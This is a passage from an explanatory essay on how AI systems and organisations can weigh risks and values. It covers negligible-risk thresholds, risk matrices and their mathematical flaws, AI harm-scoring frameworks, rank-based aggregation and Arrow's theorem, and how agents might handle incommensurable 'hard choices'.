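Small risks add up, which is a worry for a rule that ignores them. One drive to the pharmacy falls below the threshold of one in 5 million, but three such drives together exceed it, so the rule would allow each drive but not a plan to make all three. If each delivery carries the same risk as one of those drives, a company that makes a million deliveries has almost a 10% chance of causing at least one death. Risk also accumulates for an AI system that sends millions of replies, each with a tiny chance of doing someone serious harm, so the designer would have to apply the threshold to the system's whole output rather than to each reply.

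Smith shows that the problem can arise even within one action. In the example, ten pills in a pile of 10 million identical ones are poisoned, and the rest relieve headaches. If you give your friend a pill, the chance of poisoning is one in a million, which is above the threshold, so it seems you shouldn't. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in 10 million, which is below the threshold. You could then ignore all ten, which would mean that you should give your friend a pill.

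Grouping outcomes that are equally bad does not solve the problem. Suppose that the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two, the third three, and so on. These outcomes are not equally bad, so they count separately and you may ignore them all. The rule would then allow you to hand over a pill from the more dangerous pile but not from the safer one. Treating every pill as a separate outcome does not help either, because all 10 million outcomes would then fall below the threshold and there would be nothing left to evaluate.

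Smith notes that Lee-Stronach anticipates this last difficulty and makes the threshold relative, so that you may ignore an outcome only if it is very unlikely compared with the action's most likely outcome. Some outcome always remains under this rule, but which outcomes you may ignore still depends on how they are grouped. If "a painkiller" is one outcome, each poisoned pill is only about one ten-millionth as likely, and you may ignore all ten. If every painkiller counts as a separate outcome, each poisoned pill is as likely as each painkiller, and you may ignore none of them.

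Smith himself proposes judging which risks people may ignore by how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable it is. An outcome is abnormal if it would call for an explanation. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car kills someone on a short trip, something must have gone wrong, such as a brake failure. But if you take a pill at random from a pile that contains some poisoned ones and get a poisoned one, there is nothing to explain. You may therefore ignore the risk of the drive but not that of the pill, even if the poisoned pills are divided into ten outcomes. Probabilities still determine the expected values of the outcomes that remain.

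This solves the grouping problem, and it fits the common view that knowingly handing out poison by lottery is different from driving carefully. But it can be too strict or too lenient. Handing out the one poisoned pill in a pile of 10 billion would still need no explanation, so curing any number of headaches could not justify handing out a pill. Smith's rule also makes "this or that happens" only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. A fatal accident somewhere in a million careful drives would then be as abnormal as one in a single drive, and the delivery company could ignore a risk of almost 10%.

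### Priority with finite numbers

*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) defends absolute moral priorities using ordinary expected utility theory. In one such approach, as Smith explains it, each additional headache can count for less than the one before. If one headache has a value of −1, two have −1½, three have −1¾ and so on, the total approaches −2 but never reaches it. A death with a value of −2 or lower is then worse than any number of headaches, and no value has to be infinite.

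The value of a death still has to be much lower than −2 to give sensible answers about risk. At −2, a 49% chance of killing someone would be better than one certain headache. At −2 million, avoiding one headache would justify at most a one in 2 million chance of a death, and avoiding any number of headaches would justify at most a one in a million chance. Since the calculation includes every outcome, dividing the outcomes differently doesn't affect the result. Smith objects that this approach values different people's wellbeing differently. The tenth person's headache counts for 1/512 as much as the first person's, although it hurts just as much.

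Steep weights on a bounded scale have a similar effect, because the lower values can contribute only a limited amount. This approach doesn't require discounting anyone's headache, but it does require steps of equal size once probabilities enter the calculation. With weights of 343, 49, 7 and 1, a guaranteed gain of one step on the second value justifies a risk of up to one in seven of losing a step on the first, and a guaranteed gain of one step on the lowest value justifies a risk of up to one in 343.

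These weights allow far too much risk in extreme cases. If an action raised all three lower scores from −3 to +3, the 342-point gain would justify a 99% chance of losing a step on the most important value. To keep that risk to at most 1%, whatever the gains elsewhere, a designer would need a top weight of at least 34,200. Both sets of weights rank actions with known scores identically, so a designer who considers only such actions has no reason to choose the higher top weight.

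## Risk matrices and harm scores

Calculating expected utility requires a probability and a value for each outcome, and most organisations have neither for most of the things that could go wrong. Risk managers have therefore spent decades rating each hazard in words such as "likely" and "severe", turning the words into whole numbers and combining them, which is close to scoring a value profile. People can often check the results against real frequencies and losses, which is much harder with a score for freedom or respect.

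A *risk matrix* is a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Each hazard goes into a cell, and the cell's colour or score sets the hazard's priority. Often both axes run from 1 to 5 and the score is their product, so a likely event (4) with a moderate impact (3) gets 12. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) lists national risk registers, military risk assessments and international safety standards among their uses.

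Engineers use a similar number, the *risk priority number*, to decide which possible faults in a product to fix first. As Quality Digest explains, they rate each fault from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence and detection, with 10 for a fault that is severe, very likely or impossible to detect. They then multiply the three ratings and start with the fault that scores highest.

### Brakes and a rattle

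Suppose a car's brakes can fail (severity 10, occurrence 3), but the carmaker's tests nearly always catch the fault (detection 2). A door panel can also rattle (severity 2, occurrence 3), and no test catches it (detection 10). Multiplying the three ratings gives 60 for both faults, so they get the same priority. There are 24 combinations of ratings that give 60.

Krisper (2021) objects in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that better detection can greatly reduce the number without making the hazard less severe. The carmaker could reply that a fault caught in the factory never reaches a driver, so detection does reduce the risk. But multiplying the scores also fixes how much detection makes up for severity, at a rate nobody chose. In 2019 a handbook from the American and German car industries introduced an alternative that puts the most emphasis on severity and the least on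 detection.

Multiplying ratings causes another error when each level stands for several times the level below. Suppose each step up on either axis of a matrix means a tenfold increase. Hazard A is rated 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact, while hazard B is rated 2 and 3. The products are 5 and 6, so B ranks higher. But A is a thousand times as likely as B and does a hundredth of the damage, so its expected loss is ten times B's.

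Adding the ratings would give 6 for A and 5 for B, which is the right order, because each step represents a tenfold increase. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 adds ratings of this kind. The sum is sound as long as every step represents multiplication by the same factor, although Krisper rejects all arithmetic on ranks.

### The leak that looks smaller

Krisper also retells an example from the risk analyst Tony Cox. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The ounce counts as negligible damage and the 10 pounds as marginal or critical, so the first leak ranks as a medium risk and the second as a high one. But the first machine spills 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much as the second.

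The ranking is wrong because the highest frequency level has no upper limit, so 840 spills a week count the same as one. The opposite error can occur when the highest impact level has no upper limit. In Krisper's own example, a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, a product of 6. A plane that leaks 100 litres every six months scores 4 and 1, a product of 4. The car ranks higher, although it leaks only 26 litres a year and the plane leaks 200. (Krisper puts the car's figure at about 100, which understates the error.) Since the matrix overrated the rare leak in one case and the frequent leak in the other, a manager can't correct it by always adjusting the rankings in the same direction.

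### Cox's objections

Both leak examples show *risk inversion*, in which a smaller risk gets a higher rating than a larger one. Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) warns of this error and makes three related criticisms. The first is *range compression*, in which very different risks get the same rating. For example, a cell for hazards with a 5% to 25% chance of causing a loss of £1 million to £10 million covers expected losses from £50,000 to £2.5 million, a fiftyfold range.

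Assessors make this worse by mostly using part of the scale. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009) cites an analysis by Douglas Hubbard in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. If both axes followed this pattern independently, more than half of all hazards would score 9, 12 or 16.

The second criticism is *poor resolution*, meaning that a matrix can rank only a few pairs of hazards with certainty. For example, a two-by-two matrix, the smallest possible, might divide likelihood at 50% and losses of up to £1 million at £500,000. A hazard that is low on both axes has an expected loss below £250,000, and one that is high on both has an expected loss of at least that, so the matrix ranks them correctly. But a hazard that is high on only one axis could have an expected loss anywhere from almost nothing to £500,000, so it might be smaller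 than the first or larger than the second. If hazards fall evenly across the four cells, only one pair in eight consists of a low-low hazard and a high-high one. Typical matrices have more cells but group them into a few colours, and Cox gives less than 10% as an example of the share of random pairs they can compare correctly and unambiguously.

The third criticism is that a matrix can do worse than chance when likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, that is, when the likelier hazards tend to be the less damaging ones. The same small matrix shows how:

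| Hazard | Chance | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken equipment | 65% | £100,000 | Medium (high on one axis) | £65,000 |
| Staff shortage | 40% | £350,000 | Low (low on both) | £140,000 |
| Warehouse fire | 10% | £650,000 | Medium (high on one axis) | £65,000 |

The staff shortage is the largest risk and gets the lowest rating. In this table, the chance (as a fraction) and the loss (in millions of pounds) always add up to 0.75. For any hazards that fit this pattern, every one rated "medium" is a smaller risk than every one rated "low", so the matrix puts every such pair in the wrong order. Choosing at random would get half of them right.

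Eight to Late notes that negative correlations are common, because many organisations face both frequent small mishaps and rare disasters, and concludes that a random ranking beats the matrix when they occur. That conclusion is too strong, because the matrix's accuracy also depends on where the hazards lie on the grid. If chance and loss added up to 1.2 instead of 0.75, some hazards would be high on both axes and the rest would be high on only one, and the same matrix would correctly rank every "high" hazard above every "medium" one.

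Value profiles often meet Cox's condition, because the actions left after an assessor discards the dominated ones trade off one dimension against another, as the warm and frank replies to the novelist do. An action that is fairly good on both dimensions can then look worse than it is, because coarse scores don't show how close it came to the next level.

### Sorting the clear cases

A group can fill in a risk matrix in a single meeting without any data. Doing so also makes people discuss what could happen and why they disagree about it. Sutherland and colleagues note that risk managers often use a matrix to prompt thinking about outcomes and possible precautions.

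A carefully designed matrix can also separate clearly large risks from clearly small ones. Cox requires, among other things, that every hazard in the top category be a larger risk than every hazard in the bottom one. Even the small matrix above meets this condition, although it ranks the staff shortage too low. A manager could reasonably use it to deal with the "high" hazards first, provided nobody treats the difference between "medium" and "low" as settled.

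Krisper recommends replacing matrices entirely with estimated ranges for real quantities, which a computer can combine by simulation. This is good advice for fuel leaks, which can be measured in litres, but it is less helpful for a harm such as humiliation, because an assessor who replaced "severe" with "between 40 and 70" would still have to define the unit.

### Do people decide better with a matrix?

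Most criticism of risk matrices is mathematical, and few experiments have tested how people use them. Sutherland and colleagues ran two, with 2,699 participants. In the first, 1,426 people in Britain saw hypothetical flood risks in a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger toward the high-risk corner, or a short text. They then answered 18 questions that required comparing risks, such as which of two measures would reduce a likelihood more.

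People did poorly in every group, averaging 7.6 correct answers with the standard matrix, 7.2 with square cells, 7.8 with the logarithmic matrix and 7.2 with text. Only the logarithmic matrix was significantly better than text, and the difference was small.

In the second experiment, each level on the axes stood for five times as much as the one below, and all participants were told this. Some saw the levels numbered 1 to 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The first group averaged 7.6 correct answers out of 18 and the second 10.4. The second group still did better when the researchers left out the questions that people could answer by reading the ratio off the labels.

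This is the best evidence here that small integers mislead people who use them. The participants knew that the steps weren't equal, but many seem to have reasoned as if they were. But larger numbers help only if the designer knows how much larger each level is, and nobody knows this for a score such as "moderately active". Labelling it 25 would replace one unsupported ratio with another. The experiments tested whether members of the public could interpret a finished matrix, not whether organisations that use matrices prevent more harm.

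In *Do Colored Cells in Risk Matrices Affect Decision-Making and Risk Perception?*, Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023) tested whether people value a reduction in risk more when it moves a hazard into a different-coloured cell of a risk matrix. According to the researchers' leaflet, the Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, colour did bias decisions, most of all among people who were good with numbers. The sign of a value score could have a similar effect, since an assessor may work harder to raise a −1 to 0 than a −3 to −2, even if the second change helps the user more.

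### Harm and benefit tables for AI

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, worked with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory on a scoring procedure for regulators deciding which uses of AI need their attention. SCSP's *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases* (2023) has ten categories of harm, each paired with a category of benefit. Several overlap with scores for affect, freedom and relationship. For example, the harms include addiction, loss of autonomy and dehumanisation, and the benefits include companionship.

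After a quick check that the AI use could matter at all, the assessor goes through four steps:

- List the specific harms and benefits in each category.
- Rate each harm on four factors of severity (how acute it is, how widely it spreads, whether it falls unequally and how long it lasts) and four of likelihood (its probability, its frequency, how hard it is to detect and how hard it is to opt out of). Benefits have six factors.
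- Combine the ratings into a magnitude for each category, for instance as a weighted average.
- Decide whether the use is highly consequential, for instance by comparing a category with a threshold or total harms with total benefits.

The ratings can be words or numbers, from 1 ("Very Low") to 5 ("Very High"). The tables list 53 specific harms, so rating all of them on all eight factors would take 424 judgments, though SCSP lets assessors focus on the most important ones.

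SCSP correctly warns that a 4 is not exactly twice a 2, but relabelling the scores could still reverse a comparison of the averages or totals it suggests, as in the dementia case. Averaging can also hide a serious harm. If a companion app gets 5 for addiction and 1 for each of the other nine psychological harms, its average is 1.4, close to the bottom of the scale. An assessor who looked only at category averages would miss the addiction score, though a careful one would catch it, because SCSP says that a single harm can be enough to make a use highly consequential.

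The verbal anchors are a bigger problem, because SCSP describes only scores 1 and 5 in each table, and many of the descriptions are about safeguards instead of harm. Psychological injury gets 5 if the developers haven't systematically dealt with unwanted uses, and 1 if they have. A photo filter whose makers never considered misuse could therefore score higher than a therapy chatbot whose makers considered it carefully, even if the chatbot could do far more damage.

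Some of the benefit scales also have no zero. On access to opportunities, a system gets 1 if it amplifies existing inequities. On protection of liberty, it can get 1 for causing a loss of individual rights. Anyone comparing totals would count each of these harms as a point of benefit. A signed score avoids this mistake because an assessor would have to record each harm as a negative number.

The paired categories can count one fact twice. Storing personal data securely scores 1 for privacy loss and 5 for privacy protection, while storing it insecurely scores 5 and 1. If an assessor subtracts total harms from total benefits with equal weights, this one fact changes the result by eight points.

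For each category, SCSP describes what the weight should depend on but gives no number. The weight for privacy, for instance, depends on whether the system stores or manages personal data. An assessor can use this to justify leaving privacy out when there are no such data, but not to work out how many points of privacy loss offset a point of medical benefit. SCSP leaves the weights to each regulator because sectors differ, which is reasonable but means that totals from two regulators won't be comparable.

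The procedure avoids some of the problems with risk matrices. It keeps the ten categories visible, so a reader can see which harm led to a decision. Assessors are also asked to document their reasons, and the results could go in a proposed public registry. Most importantly, the procedure is used only to decide which uses of AI deserve a closer look, and coarse scores are better for that than for ranking close cases. A rule such as "look further if any harm is Very High" needs no arithmetic, though "Very High" still needs a better description.

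### Newer scores for AI risk

Multiplication remains common in newer AI frameworks. *CORTEX* (2025) multiplies a likelihood from 0 to 5 by an impact from 0 to 5, then makes further adjustments. To set likelihood, it ranks AI problems by number of reported incidents and gives a 5 to every problem in the top quarter. A problem with ten times as many incidents as another could therefore get the same likelihood score, and a harm that people seldom report would look unlikely.

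*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews a company's framework that scores hazards from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, much like a risk priority number. The reviewers gave the framework 0% for defining its method, because it doesn't explain how assessors arrive at the component scores.

Better anchors are possible, at least for likelihood. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), each likelihood level covers a tenfold range of odds and comes with everyday examples. One example for the range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 is getting heads seven times in a row, but the chance of that is 1 in 128, so it belongs one level lower. Anyone can find this mistake with a calculator, which is a small argument for numerical anchors. If the level were defined only as "unlikely", nobody could show that the example was in the wrong place.

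Severity is harder to anchor, because AI harms range from mental distress to damaged reputations. *AI Harmonics* (2025) describes agreement on numbers for such different harms as nearly impossible and proposes an index that can be calculated from a ranking of the harms alone. The index doesn't require equal steps between ranks, but people still have to agree whether distress is worse than a damaged reputation.

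## Actions that the scores cannot rank

People can often agree on which of two things is worse without agreeing on how much worse it is. Taheri, Bourgne and Ganascia (2023), in *Modelling Integration of Responsible AI Values for Ethical Decision Making*, build a procedure for moral values on this basis. They reject adding up utilities because assigning numbers can introduce arbitrary assumptions that bias the decision. Instead, each criterion only ranks the options, with ties allowed. They combine the rankings using ideas from voting theory and multi-criteria decision-making, the study of choices with several goals.

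### Three job recommenders

In their example, a company with an employment website has to choose between three systems that recommend jobs to its users. It compares them on privacy, fairness and performance, and breaks the first two down into smaller criteria. The table gives each system's rank, with 1 for the best:

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy: avoids sensitive data | 1 | 2 | 1 |
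| Privacy: uses few kinds of data | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Privacy: small-scale processing | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Fairness: gender | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fairness: race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Fairness: items recommended | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Performance | 1 | 2 | 3 |

When criteria matter equally, the procedure uses Copeland's rule from voting theory, which compares the systems two at a time. A system gets one point for each rival it beats on more criteria than it loses on, and half a point for each draw. System 1 beats System 2 on both gender and race, and the other two pairs draw. System 1 therefore gets 1.5 points, System 3 gets 1 and System 2 gets 0.5.

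When some criteria have priority, the procedure applies them in order and uses the lower ones to break ties. For privacy, avoiding sensitive data comes first. Systems 1 and 3 tie on this criterion and rank ahead of System 2, which uses people's political beliefs. System 3 then ranks first because it uses fewer kinds of data than System 1.

The published results differ slightly. They tie Systems 1 and 3 on privacy, because the formula as written uses only the first group of criteria, and they tie Systems 2 and 3 on gender and race, which doesn't follow from Copeland's rule. Neither error changes the winner. Taheri and colleagues try four ways of prioritising privacy, fairness and performance, and System 1 comes first in all four, though it shares first place in two of the published rankings. If we apply the procedure as they describe it, all four give the same order: System 1, System 3, System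 2. The priorities therefore make no difference in these cases, although the paper presents them as evidence that the framework can reflect different priorities. Ranking privacy above everything else, which they don't try, would put System 3 first.

The procedure lets the company avoid deciding how much performance makes up for using political data, but it also ignores information that the company has. Gender and racial unfairness are both gaps between two groups' rates of favourable recommendations, so they share a unit. System 1's gaps are 0.1 for gender and 0.2 for race, while System 3's are 0.3 and 0.1. System 1 is therefore better by 0.2 on gender and worse by 0.1 on race, but the procedure ranks neither system above the other. The result would be the same if System 3's gender gap were 0.9.

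### Winners in a circle

Counting wins can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose the assistant from the opening example has three new replies for the novelist:

| | Comfort | Freedom | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Reply B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Reply C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Reply A leads reply B on comfort and freedom, B leads reply C on comfort and honesty, and C leads A on freedom and honesty. If the reply that leads on more dimensions wins, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

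The Marquis de Condorcet found this pattern in elections in the eighteenth century. *Social Choice Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which each third of a group ranks three options in a different order, and every option loses to another by a two-thirds majority. The three value dimensions correspond to these three groups of voters.

An assistant that compared two replies at a time and kept the winner would always send the one it considered last. If it started with A and B, A would win and then lose to C, so it would send C. If it started with B and C, it would send A, and if it started with C and A, it would send B.

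Cycles are fairly rare in small cases. If three dimensions each rank three actions at random, without ties, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (1 in 18) produce a cycle. Taheri and colleagues try to avoid cycles by using only rules that pick the option that beats all the others, when there is one. In a cycle there isn't one, and under Copeland's rule A, B and C get one point each and tie. That tie depends on all three being available, since A beats B without C.

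### Arrow's theorem for value dimensions

Any rule that uses only the order of the scores has some difficulty of this kind. Kenneth Arrow proved this for rules that combine people's preferences. Okasha argues in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that choosing between scientific theories by several criteria has the same formal structure as an election, so a version of Arrow's theorem may apply. Morreau traces the idea of extending the theorem from voters to criteria back to 1954.

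For value dimensions, the theorem concerns five conditions, which *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) lists for the original case:

- *Completeness*: the rule ranks every pair of actions or declares them equal.
- *Transitivity*: if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, then X ranks above Z.
- *Pareto*: if X is ahead of Y on every dimension, X ranks above Y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how X and Y compare depends only on which is ahead on each dimension, whatever other actions exist.
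- *Non-dictatorship*: no single dimension decides every comparison on which it isn't tied.

No rule meets all five if there are at least three actions and the dimensions can order them in any way.

The proof is short when there are only two dimensions, such as comfort and honesty. Suppose X is more comforting, Y is more honest, and the rule ranks X above Y. Now add a reply Z that is less comforting than both and falls between them on honesty. Y scores higher than Z on both dimensions, so Y ranks above Z, and by transitivity X ranks above Z. But X is more comforting than Z and Z is more honest than X, so the rule's ranking again matches the comfort ranking where the two dimensions disagree. By independence, X ranks above Z whatever other replies are available. Repeating the step with other orders shows that the rule follows comfort in every disagreement, which makes comfort a dictator.

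Ranking X and Y as equal doesn't solve the problem. X would still rank above Z, so comfort would determine the ranking in that conflict and, by the same steps, in all the others, including the one between X and Y. The proof is longer with more dimensions, but the result is the same.

Each familiar rule escapes the theorem by giving something up:

| Rule | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Leading on more dimensions | Transitivity |
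| Dominance | Completeness |
| Lexicographic rule | Non-dictatorship |
| Copeland and Borda scores | Independence |
| Weighted sum | Independence, because it uses the sizes of the scores |

A lexicographic rule that ranks honesty above comfort makes honesty a dictator, because honesty decides every choice between actions that differ on it. This is less alarming than a dictator among people, since comfort can't be wronged by being overridden, as a citizen is when their vote never counts. The objection to the rule is the harm it does to the people affected.

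Weighted sums violate independence because the overall ranking of two actions can reverse while every dimension still ranks them the same way, as happened with the warm and frank replies when their scores were cubed. Giving up independence is reasonable if the sizes of the scores mean something. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* discusses a change that slightly benefits four children and badly harms a fifth. Ranking just the two options for each child shows only that the change is better for four and worse for one. The paper then adds imaginary alternatives, in each of which one of the first four children dies and the others get 1,001 toys. Ranking the original options among these alternatives makes it clear that the four would gain very little and the fifth would lose a great deal.

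An assessor could do something similar with a value profile by ranking the grief of the mother with dementia among a dozen familiar events, from a missed bus to a bereavement. This would show roughly how bad the grief is without any claim about equal steps. But the result would depend on the events chosen, which independence was meant to prevent.

### When every dimension agrees

The Pareto condition can fail once a rule uses weights, even though it looks like the safest of the five. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) imagine a firefighting robot that can save only one of two rooms in a burning hospital during a military blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin, and the right contains an unconscious patient.

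The robot scores each room under several moral theories, weights the theories by how many people support them, and adds up the weighted scores. Szabo and Modgil argue that the weights should also depend on the action. For example, if the robot has too little time to predict what saving the insulin would achieve, a theory based on consequences should count for less in that room's score.

Their example of what can go wrong involves two theories. Act utilitarianism judges each act by its consequences. Under two-level utilitarianism, an agent normally follows rules and calculates consequences only when the rules fall short.

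| | Left: score | Left: weight | Right: score | Right: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories prefer the left room, but the right room has the higher total. This violates the *weak Pareto principle*, which requires an action to have the higher total whenever every theory strictly prefers it. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of methods whenever context can change the weights freely enough.

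They regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox and not necessarily a mistake. In 1973, four of the six largest departments at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted women at a higher rate than men, yet the overall rate was lower for women because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. The right room's overall score is likewise higher because most of its weight is on the theory that gives both rooms high scores.

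The comparison is imperfect because an admission rate of zero means the same in every department, while the theories' scores have no natural zero in common. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores, the left room still scores higher by the same margin under that theory, but the totals become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so the reversal disappears. A weighted sum therefore needs a fixed zero when the weights differ between actions.

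Pareto can also fail when nobody adjusts the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as voters. They study reward models, which learn from pairwise comparisons to give each AI response a single score. Such a model can score one response above another even when every principle ranks it lower. In one of their constructions, two principles disagree about every pair of responses except one. The scores that best fit the many disputed comparisons put the agreed pair in the wrong order.

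More flexible models of the kinds they examine can fail in the same way. They show that, for simple linear models, evenly spread comparisons of equal size remove the problem under some further assumptions. These proofs concern idealised models, so we can't infer from them how often real systems make the error. Where a profile is available, a designer can prevent the error by discarding dominated actions before looking at any total.

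### A slightly better career

A rule may fail to rank two actions because no ranking exists. *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, by Laitinen and Sahlgren, mentions the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. If neither seems better to you after long thought, you might conclude that they are equally good.

A legal career that paid £500 a year more would be better than the original one. If the original were exactly as good as the music career, the better-paid version would also be better than the music career. But for most people in this position, the extra £500 wouldn't make the legal career better than the music career. So the two original careers weren't equally good, although neither was better.

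This is the *small-improvement argument*. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equal, and calls a choice between them hard. Others apply "incommensurable" only to values that lack a common unit. A hard choice can be trivial, such as whether to holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, or grave, such as that of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to decide whether to fight the Nazis or stay with his elderly mother.

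A single total cannot represent two actions that the scores cannot rank, because two totals are either equal or one is larger. If they are equal, any increase in one, however small, breaks the tie.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that options like these are still comparable. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Michelangelo was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, a dreadful composer she imagines, so a sculptor can be compared with a composer. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. A slight improvement in one wouldn't make him better than the other, though a large one would.

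Parity isn't transitive. Michelangelo is on a par with Mozart, and Mozart is on a par with a slightly more creative Michelangelo, who is better than the original. A program therefore can't sort actions into ordered groups whose members are all on a par with one another. Laitinen and Sahlgren see this as a serious extra burden for robots. A system couldn't work out parity from a score for each item, so it would have to learn parity from data about pairs. Although they think rival theories might avoid the problem, any theory on which a small improvement fails to settle a choice produces the same pattern of undecided pairs, whatever it calls them.

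### Vagueness or ignorance

One rival theory treats hard choices as cases of vagueness. The philosopher John Broome imagines a line of churches, ordered from most to least impressive, and compares each with Stonehenge. The churches at one end are more impressive than Stonehenge, and those at the other end are less impressive. For some churches in the middle, it is indeterminate which is more impressive, just as it is indeterminate whether some people are tall. If this is right, we don't need a fourth relation beyond "better", "worse" and "equally good".

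A smaller group of philosophers holds that there is always a correct ranking, though we may not know it. The small-improvement argument can't rule this out. Suppose you lift two suitcases and can't tell which is heavier. Adding a pair of socks to one probably won't help you tell, but one suitcase may well have been heavier all along.

Wang answers that Sartre's student would still find his choice hard if he knew exactly how much he could contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer. This is a good reply to the view that the student merely lacks facts about the consequences. It is less convincing against the view that he doesn't know how much those consequences matter.

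The dispute has some practical importance. If a ranking exists, a careful assistant might find it with further thought and should keep looking when the stakes are high, but if none exists, the search could go on forever.

### Agents that always find a winner

Wang argues that current AI agents can't recognise hard choices, because their designers build them to find the best option. One common method is a weighted sum, which always produces a winner or a tie. A self-driving car, for instance, may combine safety, comfort and progress into a single score and choose the path that scores best.

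Another method, *Pareto optimisation*, keeps every undominated option. But choosing between undominated options can be easy. In Wang's example, neither preventing the Holocaust nor having a piece of cake dominates the other if the cake counts as a separate objective. The method also doesn't distinguish hard choices from choices between equally good options. A shopper might be indifferent between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges, or might be unable to rank them. In both cases, neither bundle dominates the other.

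Language models can call a choice hard and explain why. Wang regards this as playing the part of a decision-maker, since the model has no objectives of its own at stake in the user's holiday. That seems too dismissive if the user only needs a reliable warning that the choice is hard. Wang makes a stronger point in doubting that models could learn to give such warnings from data about people's choices. Someone who books Lisbon may have already preferred it, picked it arbitrarily or come to prefer it by thinking it over, and the booking looks the same in all three cases.

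As a remedy, Wang suggests an *ensemble*, a group of scoring models that give the objectives slightly different weights. The agent prefers an option if every model scores it highest; otherwise, the choice is hard. Wang hasn't tested this idea, but it is easy to try on the original warm and frank replies to the novelist.

Suppose the models weight comfort between 1 and 2 times as heavily as honesty. The warm reply scores 2 steps higher than the frank reply on comfort and 3 steps lower on honesty, so it ranks higher only when comfort has more than 1.5 times the weight of honesty, and the models rank the two replies differently. If the frank reply's comfort score rose by a fifth of a step, that threshold would rise to about 1.67, and the rankings would still differ. If the warm reply's honesty score rose from −1 to +1 instead, the threshold would fall to 0.5, and every model would rank the warm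 reply higher. This fits Chang's account of parity, in which a small improvement to one option leaves the choice hard but a large one settles it.

However, somebody has to set the range of weights. If it ran only from 1 to 1.4, every model would choose the frank reply, and there would be no hard choice. The result also depends on the sizes of the steps between scores. If we cube the scores, the warm reply leads by 26 on comfort and trails by 9 on honesty, so every model in the original range chooses it.

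An agent that recognises a choice as hard still has no preference between the options. Chang holds that people can settle such choices by committing themselves to one option, which gives them a new reason to choose it, much as making a promise does. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that robots can't do this because they lack the will and personal authority to bind themselves. Programming a preference in advance is no substitute, because the robot would then not recognise the choice as hard, and a slightly better version of the rejected option could create a new hard choice. They also doubt that designers have the standing to make such commitments for other people.

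Their argument assumes that Chang is right about people. If committing to a career only means picking one and sticking with it, a robot can do that too. But a robot's pick wouldn't make the career the user's own choice. That matters a great deal when the choice is a career, but very little when it is a delivery route.

Wang argues that an agent must revise its objectives until it prefers one option to resolve a hard choice, and that no known AI can do this as freely as people do. Wang is also unsure that anyone should build an AI that can, because an agent that changes its own objectives would be harder to understand and to keep aligned with human values.

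### Return, ask, search or pick

The most cautious response to a set of unranked actions is to return all the undominated ones. Wang describes a study that simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers, identified the dominated ones and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. This suits a committee with months to decide, but the novelist asked for one reply. The list also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. If ten actions are ranked at random on each dimension, about three of them will be undominated on average with two dimensions, five with three and seven with four.

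Chang thinks that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a person. Laitinen and Sahlgren mention a delivery robot that phones its user, but note that this limits its autonomy. Wang points out that a car which handed every hard choice back to its driver would be useless and dangerous. When there is time, a short question is often enough. The assistant could ask the novelist whether she wants encouragement or a critique before she submits the book. It would learn from her answer how to weight comfort against honesty, which is her decision anyway. Asking works less well when the person has no better idea than the machine of what to do, as might be true of the son of the woman with dementia.

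The assistant can also look for a better option. Suppose it writes a reply that praises the strongest chapters before naming the weak ones, scoring +2 on comfort, +1 on freedom and +2 on honesty. This reply dominates the frank one but not the warm one, which is more comforting. Compared with the warm reply, though, it gives up one step of comfort for three of honesty, so every model in the original ensemble ranks it higher. A new option can therefore settle a hard choice without dominating both of the old ones. Some conflicts allow no such option, since a donated liver can go to only one patient or be split between very few.

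If the search fails and nobody is available to ask, the agent has to pick. In the related case where no option is permissible, Baum and Slavkovik count choosing the least objectionable one, asking for human input and deferring the decision as part of a machine's moral competence. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that a robot might treat the options in a hard choice as good enough and flip a coin. Wang accepts this for the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona but not for a choice like the one Sartre's student faced.

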